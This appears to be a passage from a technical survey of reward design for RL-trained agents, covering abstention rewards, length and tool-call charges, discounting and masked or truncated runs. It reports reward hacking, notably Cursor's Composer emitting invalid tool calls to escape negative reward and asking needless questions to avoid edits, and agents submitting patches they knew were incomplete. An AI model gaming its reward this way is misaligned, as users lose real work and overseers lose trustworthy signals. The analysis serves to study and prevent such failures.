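Some fixes keep the division by the group's standard deviation. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that changing the reward for a hand-back also shifts the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the advantage of every other run. They compute the advantages as usual with a penalty of 1, then add 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each hand-back, where *p̂* is the share of attempts in the group that succeeded. In single training runs, this adjustment improved the abstention score on 17 of 31 datasets and barely changed average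 accuracy (72.6% with it, 72.7% without). But it would worsen the problem at low penalties, because in a group with no success it adds 1 to an advantage that is already too large.

### A hand-back reward of 0.05

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) saw an even more complete collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed *h* for a hand-back. By the formula, *h* = 0.05 should make the agent hand back only when *p* is below 0.05.

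When training started from the unmodified model with *h* = 0, the agent handed back 1.7% of questions and answered 49.3% correctly. With *h* = 0.05 or *h* = 0.1, it handed back 99.9%. With *h* = 0.2, it handed back 92.1% and answered none correctly.

The results were very different after a warm start on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the 0.05 run in this setting, but they tried much larger rewards. At *h* = 0.2, the agent handed back 23.9% of all questions and answered 48.8% correctly. Even at *h* = 0.8, it handed back only 44.1% and answered 42.6% correctly. That reward should have made it hand back every question it had less than an 80% chance of getting right, but only 74.7% of its answers were correct, so it probably erred in the other direction by answering some questions below the threshold.

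### A reward that depends on the question

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL, sets a separate hand-back reward for each question. Before training, they run an agent that never abstains on each question several times and record its success rate, *p*, counting anything below 0.05 as 0.05. The hand-back reward starts at

*h* = 1 − *p*^γ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. Hard questions pay more for a hand-back than easy ones. A lower γ makes *p*^γ larger, which reduces the reward: at *p* = 0.25, a hand-back earns 0.75 if γ is 1 and 0.24 if γ is 0.2.

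A correction then keeps the overall hand-back rate near the rate the estimates imply. If the current batch contains more hand-backs than expected, the reward for handing back falls, and it would reach −1 if the agent handed back everything. If the batch contains fewer than expected, the reward rises towards 1.

Leaving that correction aside, answering earns an average reward of *p*, so the agent does better by answering when *p* > 1 − *p*^γ. With γ = 1, the threshold is *p* = 0.5. With γ = 0.2, it is about 0.25, since 0.25^0.2 is 0.76 and 1 − 0.76 is 0.24. Zhang and colleagues compare *p*^γ with 1 − *p*^γ, which would put the second threshold near 0.03, but the agent's chance of earning the reward of 1 is *p*, not *p*^γ. The estimate from before training stays fixed, so the agent's success probability rises above it as the agent improves. The agent should then answer more questions than these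 thresholds suggest.

The table gives averages over three sets of multi-step questions. "Precision" is the share of answers, leaving out hand-backs, that were correct.

| γ | Threshold | No warm start: correct | Handed back | Precision | Warm start: correct | Handed back | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 32.2% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 38.1% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
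| 0.25 | 0.28 | 44.1% | 26.9% | 58.1% | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| 0.125 | 0.19 | 48.7% | 10.4% | 53.7% | 54.5% | 12.5% | 62.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |

None of these runs collapsed, although at γ = 0.2 the hardest questions start with a hand-back reward of 0.45, nine times the fixed reward that made the earlier agent collapse. The correction for excess hand-backs is probably the main reason. At γ = 1 without a warm start, the agent handed back over a third of the questions, yet its answers were less accurate than those of the agent that almost never handed back. It may have handed back too often during training to learn to search well.

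Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2, which scores best on a measure that combines precision with the share of correct answers. It gets 4 percentage points more of the questions right than the fixed reward of 0.2 after the same warm start, and about the same share wrong. But for a user who gives errors a penalty of 1, γ = 0.2 scores 0.250 per question, compared with 0.299 for γ = 1 with a warm start and 0.297 for a fixed reward of 0.6. The adaptive reward therefore seems to help most when users want few hand-backs.

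The learned habit of handing questions back may also be fragile. Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL model on 507 questions whose evidence had been deleted, with a limit of four searches, and it never explicitly handed one back. It asked for a fifth search in about 60% of cases and guessed wrong in 27%. The tight limit may explain some of this, since Zhang and colleagues had trained the model with up to 20 turns, but it still handed back fewer than 1% of the questions when allowed eight searches.

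### Whether the two collapses have the same cause

Yang and colleagues' proof may explain the collapse that Zhang and colleagues report. Neither paper tests this inference, but there is a good case for it. Zhang and colleagues also divide their rewards for the final answer by the group's standard deviation, and a scheme of (1, 0.05, 0) is equivalent to an error penalty of about 0.053 with hand-backs at zero. They sample 16 runs per question. If one hands back and 15 are wrong, the hand-back's advantage is √15, or +3.87, whether the hand-back reward *h* is 0.05 or 0.5.

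This would explain why the behaviour changed so abruptly between *h* = 0 and *h* = 0.05. A group with no successful runs provides no training signal at *h* = 0 but pushes the agent strongly towards handing back at any positive value. This would also explain the effect of the warm start, because an agent that already knows how to search has fewer groups in which every run fails.

Some details fit this explanation less well. Zhang and colleagues dropped training questions on which the model had failed every time in a trial, which should have made failed groups rarer. Their reward also included scores for citing the right documents. Zhang and colleagues instead blame "lazy refusal", in which a weak model finds the hand-back first because it takes one short message, while answering takes several correct searches. Both causes could be at work, and repeating the *h* = 0.05 run without the division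 would help to separate them.

### Collapse without dividing

A collapse can still happen without the division. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering everything lost points on average. Their algorithm subtracted a mean but didn't divide. On 500 other questions that the model could answer, its median probability of choosing to answer fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

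The researchers explain that the same parameters affect a model's willingness to answer every question, so losses on hard questions also lower its willingness to answer easy ones. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the model went on answering the easy ones.

The collapse is then hard to undo. If *a* is the probability of answering, any training signal that acts on this choice is multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), which is about 0.001 when *a* is 0.001. This weakens the signal from the reward for answering an easy question, and also from the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which designers might rely on to pull the agent back. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the agent stayed silent for roughly 6,000 steps before it recovered.

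Che and colleagues made the collapse easy to provoke by choosing the mix of questions and having the model decide with its first word whether to answer. An agent that investigates before handing back might behave differently, but their result still gives designers a reason not to rely on the reward curve. If an agent loses points by answering everything and then learns to hand everything back, its average reward rises from below zero to zero. Measuring how often the agent hands back tasks it is known to be able to solve would reveal the problem almost immediately.

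Even without a collapse, the agent may not learn to respond to the penalty. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions without dividing. The prompt stated the threshold, and in one version each question appeared under thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, with matching rewards. After training, the share of questions this version answered fell by only 2 percentage points when the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85. On average, it scored barely better than it would have by abstaining on every question, and its lead over a version trained with a fixed penalty disappeared in one of three runs.

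### Agents that never try handing back

Terven and colleagues also note that the agent can learn about the downside of answering from a group only if the group contains both answers and abstentions. If all eight runs answer, the algorithm has no hand-back to compare them with, whatever the values of λ and *h*.

When a model rarely hands back, most groups contain no abstentions. Jha and colleagues measured an abstention rate of 0.03% for the untrained Granite on open-ended maths problems. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight contains an abstention. If the model abstained 10% of the time, 57% of groups would.

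*Mem-π* (2026) directly measures the effect of the starting abstention rate. It trains a model to decide when to generate a memory for an agent and when to abstain by producing a special token. When the model began by choosing that token about half the time, its abstention rate settled within about 100 steps at a level that suited each task. When the token's initial probability was near zero, the rate rose slowly to about 21% and never reached those levels.

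A warm start can supply the missing hand-backs, but the choice of examples matters. Jha and colleagues tried placing "I don't know" at random, and they also tried teaching Granite to abstain on exactly the questions it had got wrong. After the imitation stage with this second method, Granite abstained about 60% of the time, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this. At *h* = 0 the final model abstained on 96.1% of maths problems and got 1.9% right, whereas Granite trained without any warm start got 66% right.

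Yang and colleagues used hand-backs more sparingly. Of the 3,582 examples in their warm start, 246 were deleted-evidence questions, which they kept only if the model had searched at least three times before abstaining, so these examples showed hand-backs that followed a real attempt. Zhang and colleagues' warm start contained only successful searches. It gave a weak agent enough successes to compare with its failures, and the agent learned from the reward when to hand back. Before choosing the examples, a designer therefore needs to know how often the starting model succeeds and how often it hands back.

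## Charging for tokens, steps and tool calls

The rewards discussed so far depend only on how a run ends. A correct fix earns 1 whether the agent used 5,000 tokens or 500,000, although using more tokens costs the user more money and makes them wait longer. Many designers therefore subtract a charge for tokens, steps or tool calls. The charge also changes when handing a task back has a higher expected reward than continuing, and this effect depends heavily on whether the charge applies to failed runs too.

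### Charging every run or only the successes

Suppose the coding agent expects to need another 40,000 tokens to finish a fix, at a charge of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. The remaining charge, *C*, is then 0.4. A correct fix earns 1, while a wrong fix and a hand-back both earn 0.

If the charge applies to every run, continuing is worth *p* − *C*. At *p* = 0.2 this is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the agent should hand the bug back. If the charge applies only to successful runs, continuing is worth *p*(1 − *C*), or 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the agent should carry on. It should carry on even at *p* = 0.01, where continuing is worth 0.006. At that success rate, it would use an average of 4 million tokens for each correct fix.

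A charge on successes can therefore make successful runs shorter, but it gives the agent no reason to give up unless hand-backs earn something or errors lose something. With an error penalty λ and a hand-back reward *h*, the hand-back thresholds are:

- (*h* + λ + *C*) / (1 + λ) if every run pays
- (*h* + λ) / (1 + λ − *C*) if only successes pay

| Other scores | No charge | Every run pays 0.4 | Only successes pay 0.4 |
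|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, *h* = 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| λ = 0, *h* = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| λ = 1, *h* = 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| λ = 3, *h* = 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The thresholds under the two kinds of charge differ most when errors carry little or no penalty. At λ = 3 they are almost the same, because an agent that continues only with a high chance of success will usually be charged either way.

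These thresholds assume that the agent commits to all 40,000 tokens at once. As with reproducing the crash, an early check can change the decision. If the first 5,000 tokens would settle whether the fix can work, the agent incurs the remaining 0.35 charge only when the fix can work. Continuing at *p* = 0.2 is then worth 0.2 × 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.08, even when the token charge applies to every run.

### Tokens already spent

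With a flat charge per token on every run, the tokens already used don't affect whether the agent should continue. Suppose it has used 60,000 tokens and needs 40,000 more. Handing back now scores −0.6, and continuing scores *p* − 0.6 − 0.4 on average. Both scores include the −0.6, so the agent should continue if *p* is above 0.4, the same threshold as if it had used no tokens so far. At *p* = 0.5, continuing scores −0.5 on average, which is poor but better than −0.6.

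If the token charge applies only to successes, the tokens already used still affect the agent's choice, because handing back avoids the charge for them. After 60,000 tokens, a fix that needs 40,000 more would earn 1 − 1.0 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by finishing. After 80,000, the same fix would earn −0.2, so the agent does better to hand the bug back even if it is certain to fix it. A designer who charges only successes therefore needs to keep the total charge below the reward for a correct result.

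### Discounting as a hidden charge

Reinforcement learning algorithms often include a discount factor, γ, which shrinks a reward the later it arrives. If γ is 0.99 per 1,000 tokens, a reward of 1 for a correct fix is worth 0.99^40, or about 0.67, if the fix takes another 40,000 tokens. A designer may leave the discount at a library's default without considering that it penalizes taking longer.

With rewards of 1 and 0, discounting charges only successes, since a zero stays zero however late it comes. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show that when γ is close to 1, the average discounted reward is approximately

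*p* × (1 − (1 − γ)(*L* − 1))

where *L* is the average length of the successful runs. The length of failed runs doesn't appear. A mild enough discount therefore leaves the most accurate behaviour on top and favours the shorter of two equally accurate ones. A stronger discount can favour a quick gamble. If the agent could submit now with a 0.9 chance of being right, or work for another 20,000 tokens and be certain, the certain fix is worth only 0.82 at the rate above.

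Discounting also shrinks negative scores, so an agent that expects one can gain by delaying. With a penalty of λ = 1 and *p* = 0.1, submitting now is worth −0.8, but submitting after 40,000 pointless tokens is worth −0.54. Handing back for a score of 0 beats both, so the problem disappears if the agent has learned to do it. But if handing back scores −0.25, the agent does better to stall first, because after the same delay that score counts as −0.17. A charge on every run discourages stalling, because the same delay would lose 0.4.

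Ayoub and colleagues tested discounting only on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B trained with discounting used 22% fewer tokens than the version trained without it and got the same 91.1% right, averaged over three training runs. They used the strongest discount they found that didn't reduce accuracy in training, and applied it only to the reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers. They warn that a model can learn to stop early and forget how to reason if training changes it too fast.

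The results on a multi-step agent are much less favourable. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where an agent calls several apps to complete everyday tasks such as changing an alarm. The method rewards each turn for its progress, and the paper tests it with no discount and with γ = 0.95 per turn. At γ = 0.95, a success 20 turns away counts for 36% of its undiscounted value.

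| Model size | Tasks completed, no discount | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9B | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35B | 78.7% | 65.1% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs. The gap at 4B is small compared with the variation between runs, but the other two are substantial. Ma and colleagues trace the loss to groups in which every run succeeds, because the shortest run almost always gets the most credit and the agent learns to take fewer turns in general. With discounting, the 9B agent's runs were 20% shorter than with ordinary GRPO, and the losses were mainly on medium and hard tasks, which need the extra turns. The agent had no option to hand a task back, so the experiment measures lost successes but not whether discounting also changes when an agent gives up.

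### When answers collapse to almost nothing

A length penalty meant to shorten a model's answers can also destroy its ability to solve the problems. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps of standard GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. In some runs, the score for a wrong answer also depended on its length, with a weight β of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The table gives results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

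| Training run | Accuracy at the end | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Lee and colleagues conclude that this term is the main cause of the collapse. In their explanation, training keeps pushing wrong answers to be shorter until the model stops reasoning.

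The reward formula doesn't fit that explanation. It subtracts β(1 − ℓ/*L*) from the reward for a wrong answer, where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and *L* is the limit of 8,192. At β = 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 7,000 loses 0.015, so the formula penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. The analysis instead uses a penalty of βℓ, which grows with length. An appendix listing the exact rewards repeats the β(1 − ℓ/*L*) formula. Unless the code differed from the printed formula, this penalty encouraged longer reasoning in these runs, and something else caused the collapse.

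The bonus for short correct answers is a plausible cause. All five runs had it, and it was the only length term in the β = 0 run that collapsed. The evidence that a positive β makes collapse more likely is weak, with one run at each positive weight and two at zero. If the bonus alone made half of all runs collapse, all three runs with positive β would still collapse one time in eight.

The other rewards tested don't settle the question. One subtracted up to 0.3 for length from right and wrong answers alike, and accuracy fell to 68.0%, which matches the analysis. But GRPO-LEAD, which gave every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, ended even lower, at 55.8%. Accuracy held steady at 88.8% when the reward was for accuracy alone. The paper's summary reports collapse in 8 of 8 methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers and 1 of 6 others, although it describes only 11 configurations.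 The experiments are good evidence that rewarding brevity can cause a collapse, at least in one small model doing mathematics, but weaker evidence that penalizing wrong answers for length triggers it.

The analysis is still right that when every run in a group fails and only length separates their scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the charge, just as it cancelled a small λ. A difference of ten tokens can then count for as much as a difference of a thousand. In a group of 16, none of the resulting advantages can exceed about 3.9, although Lee and colleagues describe them as growing without limit. If hand-backs score 0 and every run is charged even a tiny amount, the run that quits soonest in a failed group is reinforced most strongly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a commercial coding agent, describes leaving out the division for a similar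 reason.

Lee and colleagues' own remedy penalizes length only in correct answers, comparing each one with the moving average length of recent correct answers. The penalty weakens when accuracy falls. In a single run, the trained model kept accuracy at 88.4% while using 62% fewer tokens than the untrained model.

### Hard limits and multiplied rewards

The simplest length charge is a hard limit: a correct answer within the limit earns 1, and anything longer earns 0. This often reduces accuracy, but Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the training algorithm is to blame rather than the limit. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens and found three problems:

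- Cutting off many answers made the rewards within each group noisier, which distorted the division by the group's standard deviation.
- GRPO's cap on how far one update can move a token's probability mostly held back words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.
- At the start, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half the problems, mostly because they ran over the limit, so the model learned mainly from easy problems with short answers.

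Liu and colleagues scaled the advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group, loosened the cap, and replaced problems on which all the attempts scored the same. With these changes, average length over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, while accuracy rose slightly on every one. More elaborate length penalties then gave no further overall gain, only different trade-offs between accuracy and length.

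This is good evidence that the algorithm can do more damage than the charge. It doesn't show that a hard limit suits agents, because their tasks may vary far more in how much work they need. Scoring a run that hits the limit also raises problems.

Another approach multiplies the score for correctness by a score for brevity, so that a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, sample ten answers to each problem and take the median length of the correct ones, *b*. A correct answer of *n* tokens earns

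min(1, cos(π*n* / 2*b*) + 0.8)

if it is shorter than *b*, and 0 otherwise. An answer just below the median earns about 0.8, and one at the median earns nothing, so roughly half of all correct answers score the same as wrong ones.

This formula can leave success on a hard problem unrewarded. If only one attempt in ten is correct, that attempt's length is the median, so it earns 0 and the model learns nothing from it. The formula could also discourage correct fixes if handing back were rewarded. If handing back earned just 0.05, an agent certain that its fix would be correct but slower than the median would earn more by handing the bug back.

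The method worked well on the benchmarks if training stopped early. After training, Qwen3.5-9B used 46% fewer tokens and averaged 82.8% on five tests, the same as before. A version that added the brevity score instead of multiplying, so that slow correct answers still earned 1, reached 80.8%. These results come from the 16th training step, and accuracy on one mathematics test dropped sharply after step 20. Zheng and colleagues trained only on mathematics and made only a preliminary check on tasks that use tools. The savings did carry over to tests of code, science and instruction-following.

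### Length charges in search and coding agents

Few direct measurements exist for agents that work over many steps. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) reports one for search agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions. Adding a length penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning cut the average number of turns from 5.41 to 4.66, but accuracy fell from 29.5% to 22.6%. The agent used 23% fewer tokens on easy questions and 16% fewer on hard ones, where it probably needed them.

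*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that generates search queries, explains why a flat length penalty works poorly. A response may be short because the request was obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A long response may be padded, or it may contain a step the answer needs. The penalty treats these cases alike, and in the report's experiments, continuing to apply it eventually removed the model's reasoning phase.

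Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, used a gentler charge on a 4-billion-parameter coding agent that fixes real repositories. Failed runs earn 0 and pay nothing. A completed successful run gets *N* tokens free, and after that its reward is

1 − α ln(*n*/*N*)

where *n* counts every token the agent wrote and α sets the strength of the charge. The logarithm makes each doubling of length cost the same amount. If α were 0.1, a fix would earn 0.93 at twice the free allowance, 0.86 at four times and 0.79 at eight times. The reward would reach zero only at about 22,000 times the allowance, so in practice a long run never makes a correct fix worthless, as a flat charge on successes can.

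Kim and colleagues introduced the charge in the third of five rounds of training, because the agent's runs kept getting longer and very long runs were harder to improve. Before applying the charge, they checked each group of eight runs and dropped it if all eight had succeeded or all eight had failed. Length alone would have decided the advantages in those groups. The charge limited the growth in tokens with no noticeable loss of performance compared with training without it. The final agent solved 61.5% of SWE-bench Verified.

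The length penalty doesn't discourage the agent from continuing a task it can't complete, though. A failed run scores 0 however long it lasts, and handing the task back could score no better. When the agent failed from about step 80 onwards, it nearly always submitted a patch it had already acknowledged was incomplete, often after judging the task too hard. This behavior fits the incentive, but it was the rarest kind of failure. The correctness reward would also encourage it without the length penalty, so the penalty didn't necessarily cause it.

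Cursor also uses a charge that rises more slowly as a run gets longer. It combines tokens, tool calls and turns into a single measure of effort, *x*, and subtracts

((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

where *k* and *q* set the curve. The aim is to make the agent quick on easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for example, an extra unit of effort costs a tenth as much at *x* = 99 as at the start.

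Past effort therefore affects the choice again, because it lowers the charge for the next step. If the charge also applies to failed runs, an agent with a small chance of success has reason to hand the task back early in a run, but more reason to continue if it has the same chance late in the run. That could increase futile persistence on the runs that have already used the most resources. Cursor doesn't say whether the charge applies to failed runs, and it reports no comparison with an agent trained without the charge. It does say that such charges helped the agent learn efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once.

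### Charging for tool calls

A charge per tool call can discourage the calls that help an agent decide whether to continue. In the earlier example, trying to reproduce the crash was worthwhile only if the charge for it was below 0.24. At a higher charge, the agent would skip the test and hand the bug back at once, or submit a blind fix if errors carried no penalty.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that strong tool charges early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether. They don't test this directly, although too strong a charge did reduce accuracy in their experiments. Tool avoidance can also develop without a charge. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), tool use by agents that reason about images gradually fell almost to zero under standard training, while accuracy improved. A designer who sees tool use drop after adding a charge therefore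 needs a comparison run without it before concluding that the charge caused the drop.

Chen and colleagues' alternative makes extra calls expensive only when the question is easy. They sample 16 runs of each question, at least two of them with tools switched off, and multiply each run's reward by

*d* + (1 − *d*) × e^(−β(*c* − *c*_min))

where *d* is the share of runs that failed, *c* is the number of tool calls, *c*_min is the fewest calls in any correct run, and β (1 in the main experiments) sets the strength. If 14 of the 16 runs are correct, a correct run with two calls more than necessary keeps 24% of its reward. If only two are correct, it keeps 89%.

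On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several pages, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 1.99 calls and scored 54.1 on a measure of overlap with the right answer. Without the charge, it averaged 3.49 calls and scored 51.2. On mathematics problems, the charge barely changed the number of calls, which was already close to one. Since a wrong answer earns 0 with or without the charge, this scheme gives the agent no reason to hand back a question it can't answer.

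Another option is to penalize only the tool calls that exceed a budget scaled to the task. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a task that needs four calls allows six before any penalty applies. Removing the penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. Part of the penalty's benefit is probably specific to this set-up, because another part of the reward was for covering the required steps, which encouraged the agent to make extra calls in the hope of matching one.

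A small penalty can make an agent explore more. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents trained to search for objects, identical except that one was penalised for steps that revealed nothing new. The penalty was 1/40 of the reward for success. Over 100 training steps, the penalised agent saw fewer repeated observations and covered more of its surroundings, and after the first 50 it also began to succeed more often. This is a single comparison, but it suggests penalising only uninformative steps rather than every step.

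## Scoring runs that hit a limit, break down or avoid the attempt

A penalty for effort is designed for runs that end in something the designer can score, but many runs don't. A coding agent may reach its step limit in the middle of an edit, write a tool call that the software can't read, be stopped by a hardware fault, or reply with a question instead of a fix. Designers often leave such runs out of training because any score for them would be partly arbitrary. But training then discourages only the failures that are scored, so the agent can learn to end a run that is going badly in a way that leaves it unscored.

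### How masking shifts behaviour

Masking a run means leaving it out of the training update. Group-relative training then compares only the remaining runs with one another. Masked behaviours still become more common when wrong fixes become rarer, because the probabilities of all the agent's possible behaviours add up to one.

Suppose that 10% of runs on a bug end in a correct fix, which scores 1, and 70% in a wrong fix, which scores 0. The other 20% end in a malformed tool call, and the designer masks them. The scored runs average 0.125, so without dividing by the standard deviation, a correct fix has an advantage of +0.875 and a wrong fix −0.125. In a simple model where the agent chooses directly among these three endings, a small training step moves probability from wrong fixes to the other two. Malformed calls gain 3 percentage points for every 4 that correct fixes gain, even though they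 received no reward.

A masked run has an advantage of zero, as does a run with an average score, so masking has the same effect as giving the agent the average score of the unmasked runs. Suppose the agent fixes a certain bug half the time, but in this run its third fix has just failed and *p* is down to 0.1. Continuing has an expected score of 0.1, handing back scores 0, and a masked exit in effect scores 0.5. Training therefore favours the masked exit, which gives the user neither a fix nor a report.

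The effect can reinforce itself. Suppose that after some investigation the agent is equally likely to be at a *p* of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1. The average is 0.475, so a masked exit is better than continuing when *p* is 0.3 or 0.1. Once the agent abandons those runs, the average of the remaining ones rises to 0.75, so exiting becomes better than continuing at 0.6 too.

| Where the agent takes the masked exit | Average score of the runs that count | Share of all runs that fix the bug |
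|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.475 | 47.5% |
| At *p* = 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| At *p* = 0.6 as well | 0.90 | 22.5% |

A designer who watches only the middle column sees steady improvement while the agent fixes fewer than half as many bugs. Some implementations count masked runs as zeros in the average before removing them from the update. The average in the second row is then 0.375, and the slide stops there because continuing at 0.6 is worth more.

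### Two exits that Composer learned

Cursor encountered this problem while training its coding model, Composer, on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training process. Cursor serves a version of the model to users, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model and can release the new version about every five hours.

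Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to emit invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and giving them a negative reward.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed because of what the post calls a quirk in the reward function. Without a fix, the share of replies containing an edit would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.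 The post doesn't explain the quirk or the change, and it gives no rates for the broken tool calls.

The threshold formula shows how an agent can use a question to avoid an attempt. With an error penalty of 1, an edit at *p* = 0.4 is worth −0.2 on average. If a question scores 0, it beats that edit whether or not the user's answer would help. One remedy would be to score the whole exchange and subtract, say, 0.05 for the interruption. A question that raises *p* to 0.9 would then be worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. A question that leaves *p* at 0.4 would be worth −0.05 if the agent then hands the task back, which is worse than handing it back immediately.

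Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. That seems right for broken tool calls, which leave the user with nothing. Needless questions are harder to spot in a single conversation because each may look reasonable, so the team relied on the overall editing rate to detect them.

### Endings and interruptions

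*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes runs cut off by a limit that is part of the task from runs cut off by a limit that exists only for the convenience of training.

An agent on a small grid illustrates the difference. Reaching one corner gives a reward of 50 and reaching the opposite corner gives 20, each move subtracts 1, and the episode ends after three steps. The standard agent, which had no information about the time left, always headed for the nearest goal and kept going even when it couldn't arrive in time. An agent that knew the remaining time set off only when it could arrive, and otherwise stayed where it was.

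If the limit exists only to keep training episodes short, the task would have continued, and a cut-off is little evidence of how it would have ended. In that case, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the agent's position at the cut-off, a step called bootstrapping. With bootstrapping, the agent on the same grid learned to go for the goal worth 50, even from more than three steps away.

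A coding agent whose user will pay for at most 150 steps has a real limit, and it should be told how many steps remain. *SWE-Master* adds that number to the response after every turn. If the limit only protects the training machines, an interrupted run should score roughly what it would have scored by continuing. GRPO has no value network to estimate that score, so designers use cruder substitutes.

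The table compares four of them for an agent working on a bug that it fixes in half of its runs. In this run, the agent's code has a 0.1 chance of passing, and the agent expects no further progress. Handing the task back immediately would score 0.

| How the designer scores a run at the limit | Average worth of running to the limit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Masks it | 0.5 | Run to the limit |
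| Gives it 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Tests the code and gives half the reward if it passes | 0.05 | Run to the limit |
| Tests the code and subtracts a penalty that reaches 1 at the limit | −0.9 | Hand back |

Only the rising penalty gives this agent a reason to hand the bug back, although a separate penalty for effort would also give it one in the second and third rows.

### Masking truncated runs

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent trained from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning alone. A fix that passed the tests earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. The developers masked every run that reached the context limit, the step limit or a 20-minute timeout. Over 200 training steps, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

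The main reason given for masking runs that hit a limit is that an agent can stumble on a correct fix without knowing it. It might repair the bug in its first ten steps and then edit random files until it hits the limit. If the code still passes the tests, rewarding the run reinforces the random edits too. In a comparison on Qwen3-14B, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

This is a good reason to withhold the reward from truncated runs, but a score of zero would also withhold it. The comparison seems to be between masking and giving full credit to truncated runs that pass, so it doesn't show that masking is better than a score of zero. Together AI also reports that the agent came to think less at each step and take more steps per run, and credits masking for this, but the evidence is a single training run with masking on. One would also expect longer runs when nothing discourages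 the agent from reaching the limit.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, warn against discarding very long runs from training. In their coding agent, these runs often came from repetitive loops. Discarding them removes the examples that would teach the agent to avoid looping, so the loops persist and can become more frequent. They report this as an observation and do not give loop rates for training with and without these runs.

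*DeLoop* (2026) found that training on both good and bad examples reduced looping more than imitating good ones alone. It trained Qwen3-8B on coding tasks in which the agent works from a summary of its earlier steps. The agent's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 37.7% when it imitated only the actions that broke out of loops, to 6.1% when it trained on the contrast between those actions and the looping ones, and to 15.0% with a GRPO penalty on looping actions. With both the contrast and the penalty, the agent still completed about 25% of its tasks, much as before. The loops therefore look more like a symptom of failing runs than a cause, and an agent in such a run may do better to hand the task back.

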